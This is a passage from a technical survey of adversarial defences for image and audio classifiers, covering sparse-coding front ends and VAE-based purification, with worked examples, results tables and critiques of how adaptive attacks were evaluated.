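An attacker can compute the exact gradient even when the solver takes many iterations. As long as the active atoms A and the signs of their coefficients stay the same, the reconstruction is P_A x minus a constant, where P_A is the projection onto the span of the active atoms. The Jacobian of the reconstruction is therefore P_A, so the attacker can solve for the code as usual, note which atoms are active and compute the gradient from them.

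### An example with four coefficients

Suppose the atoms are orthonormal, a clean input has coefficients (5, 3, 0.1, −0.2), and the defence keeps the two largest in absolute value. The attacker may change each coefficient by at most 0.4.

The attacker cannot change which atoms the defence keeps. The smallest coefficient the defence keeps is the second, 3, and the largest it discards is the fourth, which has size 0.2. The attacker would have to lower the second and increase the size of the fourth until 3 − δ = 0.2 + δ, which happens at δ = 1.4. For any smaller perturbation, the defence discards the last two coefficients, along with whatever the attacker added to them.

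The attack can still change the first two coefficients, for example to 4.6 and 3.4, and the classifier receives the changed values. If the classifier's score gives all four coefficients weights of size 1, the defence only halves the largest possible shift in the score, from 1.6 to 0.8, even though the assumption about active atoms holds perfectly.

Quantisation removes the attack's remaining effect. If the defence replaces each kept coefficient with its sign, every perturbation below 1.4 produces the same code, (1, 1, 0, 0).

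It also discards information, since inputs with coefficients (5, 3) and (3, 5) now get the same code. A perturbation just above 1.4 can change the code to (1, 0, 0, −1), a much larger change than the attacker made. The protection therefore depends on a wide gap between the kept and discarded coefficients. If the third coefficient were 2.8 instead of 0.1, a perturbation slightly above 0.1 could swap it with the second.

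### Linear classifiers behind a sparse front end

Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, analysed a front end that expresses an image of N pixels in an orthonormal basis, keeps the K largest coefficients and passes the result to a linear classifier. They proved that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε leaves the choice of atoms unchanged if

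c_min / ε > 2M

where c_min is the size of the smallest kept coefficient and M is the largest ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute values) of any atom. The condition is easier to meet when each atom covers few pixels. An atom of length 1 spread evenly over 16 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 4, while one spread over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has an ℓ1 norm of 28. At ε = 0.12, the smallest kept coefficient would have to exceed 0.96 in a basis limited to the first kind of atom, and 6.72 in a basis that includes the second.

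If the selected atoms do not change, the best white-box perturbation is ε · sign(P_A w), which shifts the score by ε‖P_A w‖₁. An attacker who knows only w achieves, on average over random classifiers, about K/N of the shift possible without the defence. For an attacker who also knows the front end, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give a factor of order K/N times a power of log N, provided the atoms are localised.

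A rough calculation shows how much localised atoms help the defence. Suppose the weights all have the same size and random signs, and each atom covers q pixels. Then P_A w is non-zero on at most Kq pixels, and the white-box attacker can achieve at most about K√q/N of the undefended shift. With N = 784, K = 16 and q = 16, this is 8%, compared with 14% when every atom covers the whole image.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested the front end on MNIST with a wavelet basis, which represents an image as localised patterns of different sizes, and retrained the classifiers on the sparse images. The front end kept 2% of the coefficients for a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, and 3% for a convolutional network that recognised all ten digits.

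| Task and budget | Defence | Attacker knows classifier only | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 7, ε = 0.12 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 3 or 7, ε = 0.12 | Sparse front end | 97.31% | 94.62% |
| Ten digits, ε = 0.25 | None | 8.87% | 8.87% |
| Ten digits, ε = 0.25 | Sparse front end | 88.76% | 84.04% |

The results for the linear classifier are fairly convincing, because the white-box attack is optimal as long as the choice of atoms stays the same. The network's results are unconvincing because the attack treated the network as linear around the clean image and moved once in the best direction. At ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, the network may be far from linear. An iterative attack would probably find more effective perturbations, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did not report one.

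### Stratified convolutional sparse coding

Photographs vary more than digits, and a dictionary large enough to reproduce them all can reproduce perturbations as well. Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, dealt with this by dividing the images into groups and learning a small dictionary for each. Their defence works as follows:

1. A denoising autoencoder compresses the input into a short list of features.
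2. The system finds the training images with the most similar features, which vote on the group the input belongs to. There are 4 groups for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.
3. The system rebuilds the input with that group's dictionary of 64 filters. Each filter can appear anywhere in the image, and an ℓ1 penalty keeps most of its coefficients at zero.
4. A classifier trained on rebuilt clean images labels the result.

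The table gives accuracy against attacks that did not account for the reconstruction. Attack sizes are percentages of the length of the image vector. On CIFAR-10 they were 8% for the single-step attack and 4% for the iterative one, and on ImageNet they averaged 6%.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Single step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.0% | 58.2% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse coding | 90.1% | 85.7% | 88.0% |
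| ImageNet | None | 76.1% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | Sparse coding | 72.1% | 69.3% | 67.8% |

Grouping the images contributed little, since a single dictionary for all of CIFAR-10 still gave 90.0% accuracy on clean images and 87.5% under the iterative attack. Retraining the classifier mattered more. When Sun and colleagues put the defence in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without retraining it, accuracy was 83.6% on clean images and 75.3% under the iterative attack.

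Sun and colleagues attributed the defence's effectiveness partly to the difficulty of computing a gradient through the sparse coding step, but acknowledged that white-box attacks were a serious weakness. When they attacked it using BPDA with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 1%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42%, but that version also used adversarial training, which reaches about the same accuracy without sparse coding.

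They also tried an attack that perturbs the sparse coefficients and builds the adversarial image from them, which is a form of reparameterisation. A single step of this attack, at 4% of the image's length, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 25.2%. This fits the four-coefficient example, because the rebuilding tends to preserve perturbations made of dictionary atoms.

### Keeping only the signs

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to stop attackers from using the kept coefficients by quantising them. For CIFAR-10, their front end divides the image into overlapping 4 × 4 colour patches, each with 48 values, and uses a dictionary of 500 atoms. It processes each patch in four steps:

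1. Project the patch onto all 500 atoms.
2. Keep the T = 50 largest projections and set the others to zero.
3. Drop each survivor at random with probability 0.95.
4. Replace each remaining projection with its sign, scaled by the atom's ℓ1 norm, or with zero if it is below a threshold.

A convolutional network called the decoder then turns the codes into an array the size of the original image, which an ordinary classifier takes as input. The decoder and classifier train together on the classification loss, so the decoder does not have to reproduce the image. All training uses clean images.

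The threshold is three times ε‖d‖₁, the most that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change an atom's projection. The attacker therefore cannot turn a +1 into a −1, and can only switch entries on or off. For an atom spread evenly over a patch, ε‖d‖₁ is 0.22 at a budget of 8/255, and the threshold is 0.65. Projections below 0.43 cannot cross it upwards and those above 0.87 cannot cross it downwards, although an attacker may still change which projections are among the largest T. With 225 patches per image, many projections lie near the threshold or the top-T cutoff.

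With the classifier's output averaged over ten random runs, the front end had 80.06% accuracy on clean images and 61.28% under a white-box attack at 8/255 that used BPDA and EOT. Bakiskan and colleagues then trained a second system with the same encoder and a decoder that, unlike the original's, was trained to reproduce the image. Adversarial examples made for this second system reduced the original's accuracy to 39.53%. This transferred attack lowered accuracy by over 20 points more than the white-box attack did, so the white-box gradients must have been poor.

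They also removed each part of the encoder in turn and retrained the system, with the following results.

| Version | Clean | White-box | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without quantisation | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without keeping only the largest T | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

Quantisation adds less than two points against the strongest attack on each version, compared with 23 against the white-box attack alone. Most of that larger gain came from making the gradients less useful. Keeping only the largest projections added the most against the strongest attack, about 16 points. In the version without random dropping, the white-box attack barely worked, but the transferred attack more than halved the accuracy.

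The following year, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, removed the randomness and kept only T = 15 projections per patch. They also improved the attack, which used a smooth approximation of the quantisation step, passed gradients through the 30 largest projections instead of the 15 kept, and restarted 100 times. The table compares this front end with adversarial training on the same classifier architecture.

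| Test on CIFAR-10 | Sparse front end | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.45% | 79.41% |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 37.33% | 42.03% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.6 | 60.47% | 52.09% |
| ℓ1, budget 30 | 47.13% | 19.98% |

The 42.03% figure for adversarial training comes from the stronger of two loss functions. The sparse front end does worse than adversarial training against the ℓ∞ attack it was designed for and better against the others. Bakiskan and colleagues say this is because every kind of perturbation has the same limited effect on the code, while adversarial training prepares a network for one norm. But the adversarially trained network had seen only ℓ∞ attacks, so this comparison does not show how the front end would compare with a network trained on several kinds of attack.

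The robust accuracies are also probably too high. When the attack passed gradients only through the kept projections, increasing restarts from 10 to 100 reduced accuracy from 46.89% to 38.43%. An attack with a single start and 1,000 steps left accuracy at 57.13%. Because the results depend so heavily on the starting point, further restarts would probably find more adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, found that PGD on their networks reached nearly the same loss from every start.

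Two attacks that do not use the network's gradients did much worse. One needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 3.04, whereas the ℓ∞ attack fooled the network on about half of the images with perturbations whose ℓ2 norm was at most 1.74. The other, which estimates gradients by changing one pixel at a time, succeeded on only 7% of the images it tried. Bakiskan and colleagues point out that changing one pixel usually leaves the quantised code unchanged, and that this attack's failure alone does not show the defence is secure. They designed or ran all of these tests themselves, so none of the figures is independent.

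### The encoder gap and its certificate

These front ends depend on the active atoms staying the same. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) used that condition to prove a robustness guarantee in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*. Their system solves the ℓ1 problem exactly and gives the code α directly to a linear classifier, without reconstructing the image.

For each atom, define the slack as

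λ − |dᵢ · (x − Dα)|

The slack is zero for an active atom, and for an inactive one it measures how far the atom is from becoming active. The encoder gap τ_s is the (s + 1)th smallest slack, so if the gap is positive, all but s of the atoms are inactive by at least that margin.

In the four-coefficient example with λ = 1, the code is (4, 2, 0, 0) and the slacks are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. With s = 2, the encoder gap is 0.8, which is how much the attacker would have to enlarge the fourth coefficient to activate its atom.

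Sulam and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most ν can change the label if

ν ≤ min{ τ_s / 2, ρ√(1 − η_s) / c }

Here ρ is the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest, and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The number η_s measures how far the dictionary is from preserving the lengths of vectors with s non-zero coefficients and is zero for orthonormal atoms. The first limit keeps the code stable, and the second keeps the remaining change in the code from eliminating the margin.

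Suppose the two class scores in the example are the first and second coefficients of the code. The margin is then 4 − 2 = 2 and c is √2, so the two limits are 0.4 and 1.41. The smallest perturbation that makes the scores equal lowers the first coefficient by 1 and raises the second by 1, so its length is 1.41. The certificate guarantees the label only up to 0.4, less than a third of that distance.

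The slack can never exceed λ, so the certified radius is at most λ/2. On MNIST, Sulam and colleagues used λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which limits the radius to 0.10 and 0.15. Their theory assumes inputs with a length of at most 1, so these limits are 10% and 15% of the largest allowed input length. Raising λ raises the limit but also removes more of the image from the code. On 200 test images, the certified accuracy was comparable to that of certificates obtained by adding random noise, and the certificates required much less computation.

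The certificate weakens for highly overcomplete dictionaries. Computing η_s exactly is generally intractable, but it is at most (s − 1)μ, where μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms. This bound is useful only while it is below 1. Sulam and colleagues' synthetic experiment used 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with μ = 0.054, which allows s up to 19. With 500 atoms in 48 dimensions, as in Bakiskan and colleagues' front end, μ cannot be below 0.137, which limits s to 8. A more detailed measure of overlap can improve on this, but Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may become prohibitive for the convolutional dictionaries that suit images best.

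### Transferred attacks and white-box attacks

Some networks use the LCA to compute their internal features rather than to rebuild the image. Springer and colleagues tested a deep version, in which each layer of sparse codes represents the layer below and feedback from higher layers helps determine the codes in lower ones. A linear classifier used the top layer's code to distinguish photographs of the actor Halle Berry from photographs of other people.

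Adversarial examples created by an iterative attack on DenseNet121, an ordinary convolutional network, substantially reduced the accuracy of four other convolutional networks but hardly changed that of the sparse coding model.

This experiment measured only transfer, because the perturbations were designed for a very different kind of network and nobody computed a gradient through the sparse coding model. All five convolutional networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably gave them similar weaknesses, whereas the sparse coding model learned from faces and names without ImageNet. The test set had only 150 images, so at 85% accuracy, sampling error alone would be about six percentage points either way.

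Springer and colleagues attributed the result to the stability of the code, whose relative change under attack was 0.05, compared with 0.44 to 0.68 for the hidden features of three of the networks. But the features of the fourth, InceptionV3, changed by only 0.08, and it still lost substantial accuracy. A small overall change is therefore not enough to protect a classifier. Liao and colleagues found the same problem with pixel error.

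White-box attacks on a related family of networks gave very different results. LCANets, introduced in 2022, use the LCA in the first layer of a convolutional network. Kasenbacher and colleagues credit them with state-of-the-art robustness to ordinary image corruption and adversarial attacks. *LCANets++* (Dibbo, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes them as robust to natural corruption but susceptible to white-box attacks. Three of the original LCANets developers co-wrote that paper, which makes the reported weakness more credible.

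Dibbo and colleagues applied the method to sound and added a version, LCANets++, with sparse coding in several layers. The networks had to recognise the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop". The table gives accuracy when an attacker could change each audio feature by up to 0.03.

| Attack | Ordinary network | One LCA layer | Several LCA layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Transferred from a copy | 86.4% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
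| Single step, white-box | 1.7% | 6.2% | 41.4% |
| PGD, white-box | 2.5% | 0.5% | 56.7% |

The transferred attack had almost no effect on any of the networks, including the undefended one, so this result is not evidence that sparse coding helps. White-box PGD at a budget of 0.01 reduced the network with one LCA layer to 2.8% accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 38.2%, so the LCA layer made the network more vulnerable to this attack.

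The figures for several layers look better, but PGD did less damage than the single-step attack, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list as a warning sign. Accuracy under PGD also fell only from 58.8% at a budget of 0.01 to 56.7% at 0.03, probably because the attack had stopped finding useful directions. The single-step result of 41.4% is therefore an upper limit on the network's robustness at this budget, and guessing among three words would give about 33%.

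### Density models of small patches

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, also worked with patches but did not require that only a few patterns be active. They argued that earlier defences had failed because no generative model could capture the whole manifold of complex images, and that the density of 3 × 3 patches is much easier to learn. Their system, RBF-CNN, represents this density with a set of template patches, each with a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ. A clustering algorithm chose 24 templates for MNIST and 232 for CIFAR-10.

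To rebuild a patch z, the system gives each template a score that decreases as the scaled squared distance ‖z − μⱼ‖²/2σⱼ² increases, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It draws a random variant of every template and averages the variants using these weights. It then averages the overlapping patches to form a complete image. A setting controls the amount of randomness and can turn it off.

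Sparse coding can pass a perturbation at full strength along the active atoms, and its output can jump when the set of active atoms changes. RBF-CNN blends all the templates, so its output changes gradually and always stays close to an average of familiar patches. The ideal denoiser similarly returns a weighted average of possible clean inputs, and both blur natural detail.

Nandy and colleagues argue that small perturbations hardly change the scores, and therefore hardly change the rebuilt image. Their bound shows when this holds. For a patch at a typical distance σ from a template, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the score by up to

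r + r²/2, where r = ε√n/σ

and n is the number of values in the patch. For a colour patch, n is 27, and at ε = 8/255 the numerator is 0.16. A template with a spread of 0.5 has a maximum drop of 0.38, but one with a spread of 0.1 has a maximum drop of almost 3, equivalent to a 19-fold fall in probability density. The argument therefore works for broad templates, which preserve less detail, and is much weaker for narrow ones.

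Image quilting, an earlier defence, replaced patches with similar ones from a collection of 50,000, and BPDA defeated it. RBF-CNN differs by blending a much smaller set of templates and training the classifier on the rebuilt images. Nandy and colleagues argued against gradient masking by showing that the classifier's gradients highlight recognisable parts of the image. This is weaker evidence than a failed adaptive attack, because gradients can look sensible and still fail to indicate the best attack.

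A patch model also has no information about how patches fit together. Closing the open side of a "3" to make an "8" uses only strokes and curves that are common in normal digits, so every patch in the altered image could match a template well. The defence can remove patterns that never occur in natural patches, but it cannot detect a perturbation that arranges ordinary patches into the wrong picture.

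## Variational inference

Unlike a patch model, a variational autoencoder (VAE) models the whole image at once. It describes an image with a short list of hidden numbers z, called latent variables, and assumes that each image arises in two steps:

1. Draw z from a fixed distribution p(z), normally a standard Gaussian.
2. Feed z to a decoder network d and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its output, which gives the image x.

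The second step defines p(x|z), the probability density of an image given its latent variables. To purify an input, the defender looks for values of z that could have produced it and returns the decoded image d(z). A perturbation can then affect the output only by changing z.

### The posterior and the ELBO

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of z for a given image, called the posterior:

p(z|x) = p(x|z)p(z) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x|z)p(z) dz

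The integral covers every possible z and usually has no closed form because the decoder is a neural network. Approximating it on a grid of only ten values for each of 32 latent variables would take 10³² runs of the decoder.

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution q(z|x). In a VAE, an encoder network reads the image and outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each latent variable, and q is the Gaussian with those values. For any choice of q,

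log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. The ELBO is therefore a lower bound on log p(x). It has a second form that does not involve the exact posterior:

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Apart from a constant, it is minus the average squared error ‖x − d(z)‖² divided by 2σ². The second term charges for moving q away from p(z), and for Gaussians the charge is

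½ Σ (μᵢ² + sᵢ² − log sᵢ² − 1)

A latent variable with μ = 0 and s = 1 has no KL penalty but carries no information about the image. One with μ = 3 and s = 0.1 has a penalty of about 6.3. Whether the reduction in reconstruction error outweighs that penalty depends on the noise level σ, since a squared error of 1 lowers the ELBO by 50 when σ = 0.1 but only by 0.5 when σ = 1. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to maximise the ELBO on clean images.

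A defender can purify an input in a single pass through the encoder and decoder. This is fast, but the process is differentiable, so an attacker can use PGD, with EOT if the system samples z at random. A defender can instead run an optimisation for each input, changing z or the image itself until the result is more probable under the model. That takes many passes through the networks and makes gradients harder to compute, so the attacker needs BPDA or a similar attack.

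### Defense-VAE

Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, trained a VAE on pairs of images, much as one trains a denoising autoencoder. The encoder receives an attacked image x̂, and the decoder has to produce the clean image x. The loss is

−E_{q(z|x̂)}[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x̂) ‖ p(z))

They made 12 attacked versions of every training image, using three attacks with four settings each. Two took a single gradient step, one of them after adding random noise, and both used ℓ∞ budgets from 0.25 to 0.4. The third was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches iteratively for a small ℓ2 perturbation.

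The table shows accuracy averaged over these three attacks and several classifiers. The single-step attacks had a budget of 0.3. In the "fine-tuned" version, the VAE and classifier were also trained together.

| Dataset | Classifier, no attack | Classifier, attacked | Defense-VAE | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.05% | 7.56% | 94.90% | 97.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.05% | 10.34% | 79.24% | 86.31% |
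| CelebA (male or female face) | 95.19% | 5.32% | 91.63% | 94.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.63% | 5.39% | 44.27% | 50.43% |

Li and Ji call these attacks white-box, but they computed them on the classifier alone and report no attacks on the VAE and classifier together. Their CIFAR-10 results are also hard to compare with other results because a budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255.

They also trained the VAE on the two single-step attacks alone and tested it on Fashion-MNIST with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Accuracy was between 31% and 44%, depending on the classifier, compared with 74% to 87% when training had included that attack. Adding a different iterative attack to the training set recovered most of the lost accuracy. Like the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, the VAE had largely learned to undo particular kinds of perturbation, and an attack computed through the VAE itself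 would be another kind it had not been trained on.

Defense-VAE is fast because it needs only one pass. It purified 1,000 images in 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN's search took 442 seconds.

### MAD-VAE

In *MAD-VAE*, Morlock and Wang (2020) tried to improve Defense-VAE by organising its latent space by class. Part of their motivation was a theorem about generative models whose latent distribution has fewer separate pieces than the data. They tested two extra losses on MNIST, separately and together. One penalised the VAE when a fixed classifier mislabelled the reconstruction. The other pulled the latent vectors of each class towards a common centre and pushed them away from the centres of other classes.

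Both losses helped against attacks on the classifier alone. Under PGD, for example, accuracy rose from 97.25% for Defense-VAE to 98.83% with the classification loss.

Morlock and Wang also used an attack that targets the purifier. It searches for two latent vectors that decode to similar images but receive different labels, so it needs no gradient through the encoder. Plain Defense-VAE had 44.4% accuracy under this attack. The three MAD-VAE versions, whose changes had improved the earlier results, did slightly worse, with accuracies between 38.6% and 43.5%.

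Some of these failures may not be real errors. The attack allowed larger changes than Carlini and Wagner had needed on average against MagNet, and in one example, with an ℓ2 distance of 3.82, the image seemed to have turned into a different digit. The true robust accuracy of Defense-VAE against this attack could therefore be higher than 44%, although other adaptive attacks might reduce it.

### One reconstruction per class

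Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, used a conditional VAE, in which both the encoder and the decoder also receive a class label. Training uses only clean images with their correct labels. The correct label of a test image is unknown, so PuVAE tries all of them:

1. Give the encoder the input and one of the ten labels, and sample 32 latent variables.
2. Decode them with the same label to get a candidate image.
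3. Repeat for the other nine labels.
4. Keep the candidate closest to the input in root-mean-square pixel error, and pass it to the classifier.

The training loss weights the reconstruction error by 0.01, the KL term by 0.1 and a classification loss on the output by 10. These weights make the decoder produce a typical member of the requested class even when the input belongs to another class. The final label therefore depends largely on which candidate is closest to the input. To fool the system, an attacker only has to bring the input closer to the candidate for a wrong class than to the one for the right class.

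Hwang and colleagues reported only attacks on the classifier. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10, and also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack. Across two classifiers per dataset, accuracy with PuVAE was 81% to 93% on MNIST, 45% to 81% on Fashion-MNIST and 32% to 36% on CIFAR-10. Without PuVAE, the CIFAR-10 classifiers had at least 80% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy with PuVAE varied little between attacks, so the main problem was probably that its reconstructions lost too much of each photograph.

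Ten reconstructions are still much cheaper than a long search. PuVAE processed 128 MNIST images in 0.11 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds for Defense-GAN.

Analysis by Synthesis, which Schott and colleagues proposed for MNIST in 2018, also compares one explanation of the input per class. It trains a separate VAE for each digit and, for every test image, searches each model's latent space for the z that best explains the image. The label is the digit whose model gives the highest lower bound on the image's log-likelihood. Because it has no separate classifier, the method is strictly a generative classifier, not a purifier. Optimising z avoids relying on an encoder's estimate, but the computation grows with the number of classes, and each class needs enough data to train its own model. Schott and colleagues tested the method with an attack written specifically for its structure, which PuVAE's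 evaluation lacked.

### On-manifold attacks on face recognition

A purifier that only returns inputs to the data manifold cannot remove an on-manifold perturbation. Zhou, Liang and Chen argue in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* that the ELBO covers both off-manifold and on-manifold perturbations. An off-manifold perturbation leaves detail that the decoder cannot reproduce, so the reconstruction term gets worse. An on-manifold perturbation moves z towards improbable values, so the KL term grows.

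A-VAE shrinks a 128 × 128 photograph of a face to 32 × 32 before encoding it. It then samples 1,000 latent vectors from a distribution whose KL divergence from p(z) is at most 0.03, and decodes them into 1,000 full-size faces. The recognition network receives the face whose pixels are closest to those of the original photograph.

The VAE learns to generate faces that a second network, trained to distinguish generated faces from real ones, classifies as real. Training omits pixel error, which would teach the decoder to keep every detail of the input, including perturbations. Shrinking the input less preserves more of the person's identity but also more of the perturbation. At 16 × 16, the model seemed to ignore the input and draw a new face.

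Zhou and colleagues trained A-VAE on 494,414 faces and tested it on 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person. The recogniser classified each pair as matching or not. The table gives its average accuracy, with ℓ∞ budgets in brightness steps.

| Attack | No defence | A-VAE, attacker knows recogniser only | A-VAE, white-box (BPDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
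| Single step, 4 | 45.2% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| Single step, 8 | 24.5% | 75.3% | 55.2% |
| PGD, 8 | 0.3% | 82.8% | 57.3% |

Half of the pairs match, so a system that always gave the same answer would score 50% under any attack. In these white-box tests, A-VAE scored only 5 to 7 points more than that at a budget of 8.

The attack was probably weak as well, because a single-step attack did more damage than PGD. In the same experiments, the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues had 51.8% accuracy under white-box PGD but 39.8% when the attacker did not know about the denoiser. This also suggests that the attack was weak, and Athalye and Carlini had already broken this denoiser with ordinary PGD.

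For the on-manifold test, Zhou and colleagues encoded a face, adjusted its latent vector over five steps to fool the recogniser, and decoded the result. A-VAE judged 64.4% of same-person pairs and 68.7% of different-person pairs correctly, compared with 8.0% and 45.1% without a defence. This supports the idea that sampling from the probable region can reverse some on-manifold changes. But the attack did not limit the pixel changes, and some of the faces looked noticeably different from the originals, so it is unclear how many were valid adversarial examples.

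### Correcting the image by raising its ELBO

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, kept the image and used the VAE to correct it. Their classifier reads the latent variables instead of the purified image. The encoder, decoder and classifier h train together on clean images to maximise

ELBO(x) + λ · E_q[log h_y(z)]

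where h_y(z) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y, and λ = 8. Because the label and the reconstruction come from the same z, an attack that changes one tends to change the other. On digits, for example, an image that the attacker has made the classifier call a "2" may also have a reconstruction that looks like a 2. The reconstruction then differs from the input, which lowers the ELBO and shows the defender which way to correct the image.

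At test time, the system looks for a correction e to the input x that raises the ELBO. It starts from random values within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and repeats

e ← clip(e + α · sign(∇ₑ ELBO(x + e)))

for 32 steps, where the clipping keeps e within the limit and the pixels within their valid range. This is PGD with the defender's objective in place of the attacker's. The system makes 16 attempts from different random starts and keeps the one with the best score.

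A theorem explains why the correction needs a limit. Suppose people would give the same label to every image within a distance τ of a clean image, and the autoencoder reproduces clean images with an error of at most κ. If the attack and the correction each move the image by at most (τ − κ)/2, and the corrected image also has a reconstruction error of at most κ, then by the triangle inequality its reconstruction lies within

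(τ − κ)/2 + (τ − κ)/2 + κ = τ

of the clean image. The reconstruction therefore still shows the right class. The classifier gives the right label too, provided that it always agrees with what a person would see in the decoder's output. Nobody can guarantee that agreement for a trained network, and the search may not find a suitable correction, so the theorem does not certify the actual system.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack targeted the classifier without accounting for the correction, while BPDA included it. The first three systems use a small encoder.

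| System and what the correction improves | Clean | AutoAttack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, reconstruction error | 87.80% | 13.74% | 0.70% |
| VAE, reconstruction error | 78.51% | 51.63% | 43.02% |
| VAE, ELBO | 77.97% | 58.78% | 47.43% |
| VAE with larger encoder, ELBO | 85.12% | 63.16% | 57.15% |
| VAE with adversarially trained encoder, ELBO | 85.14% | 63.73% | 60.52% |

Most of the improvement comes from training the VAE and classifier together. With the same small encoder and the same correction, replacing the ordinary autoencoder with a VAE raises accuracy under BPDA from under 1% to 43%. Using the ELBO in the correction raises accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 but lowers it by two points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

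The defence reduced clean accuracy from 94.82% to 85.12% with the larger encoder. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images for each of its 100 classes, clean accuracy fell from 72.37% to 42.96%, and accuracy under BPDA was 16.87%. Correcting a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images took 17.65 seconds, or about 0.07 seconds per image, which Yang and colleagues estimate is roughly 100 times as long as ordinary classification.

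The adaptive evaluation is better than for most VAE defences but still leaves room for stronger attacks. Besides BPDA, Yang and colleagues tried an attack that fools the classifier while keeping the ELBO high, but it did less damage. Their BPDA attack replaced the correction with the identity function. Because every step uses only the sign of a gradient, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the correction unchanged, so the purifier's exact derivative is also the identity for nearly all pixels. Larger changes flip many of the signs, which neither gradient captures. An attacker could replace the sign with a smooth function and differentiate through all 32 steps. The figure of 57% is therefore an upper limit that such an attack might lower considerably. It is already below the 70.69% that Yang and colleagues list for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison.

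Several of the same researchers later applied the correction to patch attacks, which change a small area of the image as much as the attacker likes. *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports large improvements in accuracy on CelebA and Fashion-MNIST.

### The wrong noise level or latent dimension

All of these methods assume that the VAE has separated natural variation, which the latent variables should describe, from noise, which they should leave out. In *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020) argue that such a defence needs accurate values for the noise level and the number of latent variables, and that maximising the ELBO can select the wrong ones.

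A linear VAE shows why this matters. Suppose that one latent variable moves the image along a single direction with weight w. Given a component v of the input in that direction, the posterior mean of z is wv/(w² + σ²), and decoding it multiplies v by the ideal denoiser's factor for Gaussian data, with w in place of the spread s:

w² / (w² + σ²)

If the model has a spare latent direction, along which natural images do not vary, and w = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the reconstruction keeps 96% (0.25/0.26) of a perturbation in that direction. Without the spare direction, it would keep none of the perturbation.

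Spare latent variables in a linear VAE weaken the defence when the noise estimate is too low. Training matches w² + σ² to the total variance of the data along the direction. If the data contain only noise there, with variance 0.01, and σ² is also 0.01, the model learns to set the spare weight w to zero. But if σ² is wrongly 0.0025, then w² becomes 0.0075, and 75% of a perturbation gets through.

Overestimating the noise variance σ² removes real content from the input. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and natural variation adds 0.02 along one direction, the correct model keeps 67% of the input's component along that direction. A model with σ² = 0.02 keeps 33%, and one with σ² = 1 keeps none. Yacoby and colleagues note that practitioners often set σ² to 1 without examining the data.

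The ELBO can mislead because it equals the log-likelihood minus the mismatch between q and the exact posterior. It therefore favours models whose posteriors are easy to approximate with a simple Gaussian, even if they describe the data less well. Yacoby and colleagues demonstrated errors in both directions on artificial data for which they knew the right answer:

- **Too much noise.** On points arranged along a spiral, the true noise variance was 0.01. Fitting it to a trained model gave 0.014, and learning it together with the model gave 0.020.
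- **Too many latent variables.** Data shaped like a figure 8 needed one latent variable, but the ELBO preferred two, with less noise. Points near the crossing could have come from two distant values of z, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. A second latent variable separates the two branches.

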